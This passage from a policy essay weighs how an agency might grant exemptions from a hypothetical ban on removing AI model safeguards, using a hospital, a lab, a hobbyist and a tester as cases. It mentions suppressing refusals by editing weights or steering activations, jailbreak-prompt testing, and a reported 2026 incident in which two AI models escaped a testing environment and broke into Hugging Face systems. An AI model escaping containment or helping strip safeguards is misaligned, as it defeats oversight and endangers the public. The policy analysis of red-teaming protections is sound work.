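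The second term is harsh because it also bans accidental removal. If it banned only deliberate removal, the hospital could fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. But people could then claim that deliberate removal was accidental, so the test uses the stricter version.

| Petitioner | What they would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital fine-tuning a model on its discharge letters | Fine-tuning weakens the refusals, and no method that preserves them works well enough | Granted for internal use |
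| Laboratory removing refusals to measure dangerous abilities | Tests on the unaltered model miss dangers, and the laboratory can contain the altered copy | Granted with strict conditions |
| Hobbyist publishing a model without safeguards | No proof would be enough, because the agency cannot permit distribution | Rejected at the petition stage |
| Tester probing unmodified weights | The ban covers the tests in the first place | Refused as unnecessary |

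### The hospital

The hospital could easily define its class as capable language models that healthcare providers fine-tune on their own records to draft documents for staff. Apart from the ban, the use is lawful if the hospital complies with patient-privacy law and the model's licence.

A hospital seeking an exemption would have more trouble proving harm after the first round. In that round, the ban would not yet be in force, so the hospital could fine-tune the model and measure how much its refusals weakened. In later rounds that experiment would be illegal, so a hospital that wanted to use a new kind of model would have to rely on research into other models.

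Opponents would then suggest alternatives, as film studios do when they tell teachers to record the screen. A developer might offer to fine-tune a hosted version, or point to the newer methods that try to preserve refusals. The hospital would need to have tried these and found that the drafts got worse, or explain why it can't send patient records to another company. If an alternative worked, the petition would fail, but the hospital could use that method without an exemption.

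Under the first factor, availability, a developer could also argue, as the film studios did, that it would publish less if users were free to weaken the safeguards. This argument is less convincing for models, because developers have been publishing weights for years without a ban on such changes.

A model that stays inside the hospital poses little danger to the public, so the agency would probably grant the exemption for internal use.

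### The laboratory

The laboratory would have a clearer case than the AI researchers had in 2024, because the imaginary law plainly bans what the laboratory wants to do. The laboratory could name tests it had already run and show that they were about to become illegal.

A tester would still have to show why it needs to remove the refusals. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss would be good evidence. If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have answered correctly.

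Developers might reply that they run such tests themselves and invite selected outsiders to help. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, consider invitation programs a poor substitute for independent access. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programs, and that applicants without connections may never hear back. This comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is.

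The agency would worry most about a leak, especially if the laboratory had trained the altered model to be more dangerous than the original. It could require the laboratory to use offline computers and forbid it from publishing the weights. A university or government institute that accepted those conditions would probably satisfy the agency.

An independent researcher might take the same precautions but find them harder to prove. The agency could be tempted to admit only accredited institutions, as New York does in its exception for academic AI research. The disclose.io review objects that independent researchers get no equivalent exception. The copyright exemption for security research has never required researchers to belong to an institution, and nothing in its record suggests that it should have.

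### The hobbyist

The agency would have no power to permit distribution, so it would reject a petition to publish. The hobbyist could ask only to alter a model at home, and would have to name a lawful use that the safeguards prevent.

One such use arose in July 2026, when two of OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, according to the disclose.io review, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. A security team could cite this incident in a petition for a narrow exemption. A hobbyist who just disliked refusals would have a much weaker case, and the agency would ask why a model released with few safeguards wouldn't meet their needs.

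If publishing such models is dangerous, this is the right result, but it comes from the ban on distribution, and the exemption process adds nothing. The ban also may not stop many publishers, since many use pseudonyms. People who intend to ignore the law have no reason to file a petition, so the agency would spend its time on people who intend to obey it.

### The tester

The tester types awkward questions into an unmodified model and records the answers. This doesn't weaken any safeguard, so the tester doesn't need an exemption, and the agency should refuse the petition for that reason.

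A refusal like this can be useful. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that the Hacking Policy Council was pleased with what the Copyright Office clarified when it refused the AI researchers an exemption in 2024. But people can easily read too much into such a refusal. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen wrote for HackerOne that the decision "clearly states" that using jailbreak prompts or opening a new account after a ban does not violate Section 1201. The Register's wording was more cautious, so a tester who relied on Cohen's summary would be taking more risk than they realized.

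The imaginary law would also have unclear boundaries. A researcher can suppress a model's refusals by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without changing the file of weights. This has much the same effect as editing the weights, but it isn't obvious that it counts as changing the model. A careful researcher might petition for an exemption and wait more than a year to learn that they didn't need one. An agency that answered such questions in writing within a few weeks would serve researchers better.

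### Fourteen months, or fifty

Exemptions from the current copyright round should take effect in October 2027, 14 months after the petition deadline, and expire in October 2030, about 50 months after the deadline.

Fourteen months is the shortest wait. A hospital that discovered its need the day after the deadline would wait three years for the next one and then another 14 months, or 50 months in all. If needs arise evenly over the three-year cycle, the average wait is:

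18 months until the next deadline + 14 months of procedure = 32 months

Open models are improving so quickly that an exemption naming particular models would be out of date before it took effect. An exemption that described the hospital's use would stay useful longer, because the hospital could apply it to whatever model was best in 2027.

In the laboratory's case, however, the same flexible wording could put the public at risk. The U.S. Copyright Office normally accepts no new evidence after the opponents' deadline, which falls in February 2027. An agency on the same schedule would rely on evidence that was at least eight months old when the exemptions began and more than three and a half years old when they ended. It might reasonably conclude that a university could be trusted with altered versions of 2026 models, but the exemption would also cover models released in 2030, which could be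 far more dangerous.

Suppose that in May 2027 an independent group showed that an altered model could guide a novice through making a virus. Under the Copyright Office's rules, anyone submitting evidence late has to show good cause, and the Office may still decline to accept it. An AI agency would need a rule requiring it to consider late evidence of this kind.

The process could also limit each exemption to models that score at or below a set level on specified tests. Copyright exemptions have no such limit and don't need one, because copying a film does not become more dangerous from one rulemaking round to the next.

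### Allowing changes by default

Congress could reverse the default and allow every kind of change to a model except those the agency had listed and shown to be too dangerous. The hospital could then start work at once. If the evidence about a change was evenly balanced, the change would stay legal, whereas under the imaginary law it would stay illegal.

This suits the way people use open models, since most alterations don't involve removing safeguards. But the agency might not list a dangerous change until after somebody had published the altered model. That delay would do limited harm if the model writes insults, but a single release before the ban could be disastrous if the model can help with a biological weapon.

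Congress could therefore list a few of the worst dangers at the outset and leave the rest to the agency. Each entry would need to describe a result, such as a model failing a named safety test, because many techniques can produce the same result.

### A standing permission for research

Congress could also write conditions for good-faith research into the statute, with no expiry date. The laboratory would then judge for itself whether it qualified, as security researchers do under the copyright exemption, and would not have to wait.

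Longpre and colleagues offer a starting point. They extend the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which closely matches the one in the copyright exemption, to research on any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. The extended definition would cover research on biased medical advice as well as security flaws.

Some laws distinguish researchers from attackers by whether the work was authorized. Connecticut's frontier AI law, in force since October 2026, defines a cyberattack as access to a system without authorization or beyond what the owner granted, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. The disclose.io review recommends this definition to other states but notes that it isn't a safe harbour, because a developer can still treat the test as misuse. None of the ten bills includes a safe harbour for good-faith security research.

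Authorization would be a poor test for open weights because people who run a model on their own computers can authorize themselves. A standing permission would instead have to depend on how researchers contain the altered model and whether they publish it.

The risk is that nobody examines a claim of good faith until something goes wrong, which is too late if the model has leaked. The agency could require laboratories to register what they are altering and where they keep it, without making them wait for approval. Some independent researchers would object even to registration, and security researchers have managed without it.

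### Renewals and advocates

In 2026 the Copyright Office received eight petitions to renew the exemption for repairing medical devices, according to Gayed. In 2023 it received none to renew the exemption for disabled players. An agency that started renewals itself would avoid the duplicated work and the accidental lapse.

Before renewing an exemption for AI models, the agency should do more than check whether anyone objects. It could repeat the safety tests on current models and use the results to decide whether to renew, narrow or end the exemption. The results would be better evidence than a petitioner's declaration that nothing important has changed. However, officials may be slow to admit that they granted an exemption by mistake, so the agency would need to publish the results and let outsiders challenge them.

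Public money for advocates would help those who can't afford to take part, such as a small hospital with no lawyer to spare. Weinberg recommends this for copyright, where the underrepresented are mostly users. In the imaginary process, the public might need an advocate even more. Copyright owners oppose exemptions because they have money at stake, but a developer that gives its weights away may not care what people do with them. A developer that sells hosted fine-tuning might oppose the hospital for commercial reasons and ignore the hobbyist. The people whom an altered model might hurt don't yet know who they are and have no trade association to represent them.

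One advocate could hardly represent both the hospital and the possible victims, so Congress would probably have to pay for two. Funding wouldn't guarantee good evidence either. The AI researchers in the 2024 rulemaking were well organized but still couldn't name a project that Section 1201 had stopped.

### Emergency powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office.

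With a similar power, the agency could suspend an exemption within days. The laboratory could stop its tests and restrict access to its altered models. A website could take down a file, but it could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

The agency could use the same power to grant permission quickly. Investigators responding to an attack, like those at Hugging Face, might need a model without refusals that night. Granting permission quickly seems at least as valuable as the power to suspend, because it would help people who obey the law and would otherwise have to wait.

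Officials under pressure after an incident might also suspend research that could explain it. Congress could limit that risk by making each order expire after, say, 60 days unless the agency published its evidence and heard from the people affected.

### Power over distribution

If the agency could also approve distribution, the hospital could share its model with a smaller hospital, and two laboratories could check each other's results on the same altered copy. The agency could consider the hobbyist's request on its merits. It might let someone publish a medical model whose refusals had weakened slightly, but not one that helped with weapons.

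Only this change and reversing the default would alter who may do what in the four cases. The other changes would mostly lead to the same results, faster or at less cost.

It is also the riskiest power to grant, because nobody can undo a publication and a permit to publish invites a free-speech challenge. Congress could reduce both problems by letting the agency approve transfers only to named recipients who accept security conditions. Publicly releasing any model whose safeguards had substantially weakened would remain illegal, even for honest publishers and the hobbyist.

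### Promises from AI companies

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. To keep people who misuse its models from claiming this protection, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

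Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who also co-wrote the paper, took the safe harbour proposal to federal policymakers that June. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not yet do the same for AI safety research. Federal guidance has since moved slowly. A January 2025 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended a safe harbour for outside safety researchers, but the guidance is voluntary and had no final version by August 2026, according to the disclose.io review.

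HackerOne (2026) launched an industry version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their AI systems in good faith, and to support those researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized research. HackerOne sees a need for this partly because the Justice Department's policy on security research may not cover all AI research.

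It isn't clear how many AI developers have signed up. By May 2026, 171 of 590 programs (29%) had adopted the older HackerOne safe harbour for security research, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). That count is only a rough guide, because the audit is unsigned and covers only the programs that one researcher's account could see.

Good faith is also harder to define for AI than for security. Under the older safe harbour, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion, tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and refers disagreements to common best practices. Security researchers have had decades to develop these practices, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers disagreed widely about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts they had used.

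The promise about accounts is irrelevant to open weights, but the legal promise could still matter. Meta could almost immediately exempt good-faith testers from its ban on removing safety measures, without waiting for a legislature or an agency.

A company can make such a promise quickly, but it can also withdraw it, or interpret it narrowly when a researcher embarrasses the company. The promise cannot bind prosecutors, and it would be no defence under the imaginary law, because a developer can't waive a public ban. It also wouldn't help the hospital, which isn't doing research.

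### Permanent exceptions in Canada

Canada has banned breaking digital locks since 2012. Two acts that became law on 7 November 2024 added exceptions. One lets people break a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product that contains software, and the other lets them do it to make a product work with other products. Neither exception expires, and nobody has to petition for either.

A similar exception for models might let organizations fine-tune them for internal use, provided they did not set out to remove safeguards. The hospital could then rely on the statute indefinitely without having to file a form.

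But Canadians waited twelve years between the ban and the repair exception. Canada's cabinet can add some exceptions more quickly by regulation, but repair campaigners still went to Parliament. If legislators drafted an exception for AI badly, people could keep using the loophole until Parliament or Congress closed it. Permanent wording works best for stable activities such as repair. Fine-tuning a model for discharge letters may be stable enough too, but testing models for dangerous abilities probably isn't.

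The repair exception also leaves the problem of tools unsolved. Campaigners complained that it lets owners break a lock but doesn't let anyone sell them the tools to do it.

### Complaints in the United Kingdom

Since 2003, British law has let people complain to the Secretary of State, a government minister, if a digital lock stops them from doing something that copyright law permits. The minister can order the copyright owner to provide a way to do it. A US exemption, by contrast, lets a teacher decrypt a disc but doesn't require the studio to help.

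People seem to have used the procedure very little. It does not apply to computer programs, or to works that people get online, on demand, under agreed terms, so it would be of no direct use to someone who wanted to change an AI model. A legislature could still borrow the design.

The laboratory would benefit most if the model was hosted. It could then ask the agency to make the developer provide a version without refusals, under secure conditions. An exemption can't compel the developer to do that. With open weights, the laboratory can usually remove the refusals itself.

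Even with open weights, the hospital might gain something by asking for a fine-tuning method that preserves the refusals. This would put the technical work on the company that knows the model best. A large developer could probably manage the work, but a small one might stop publishing weights to avoid the obligation.

Complaints also take time, and their success depends on an official who may choose not to act. An order would be hard to enforce against a developer with no office or assets in the country, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.
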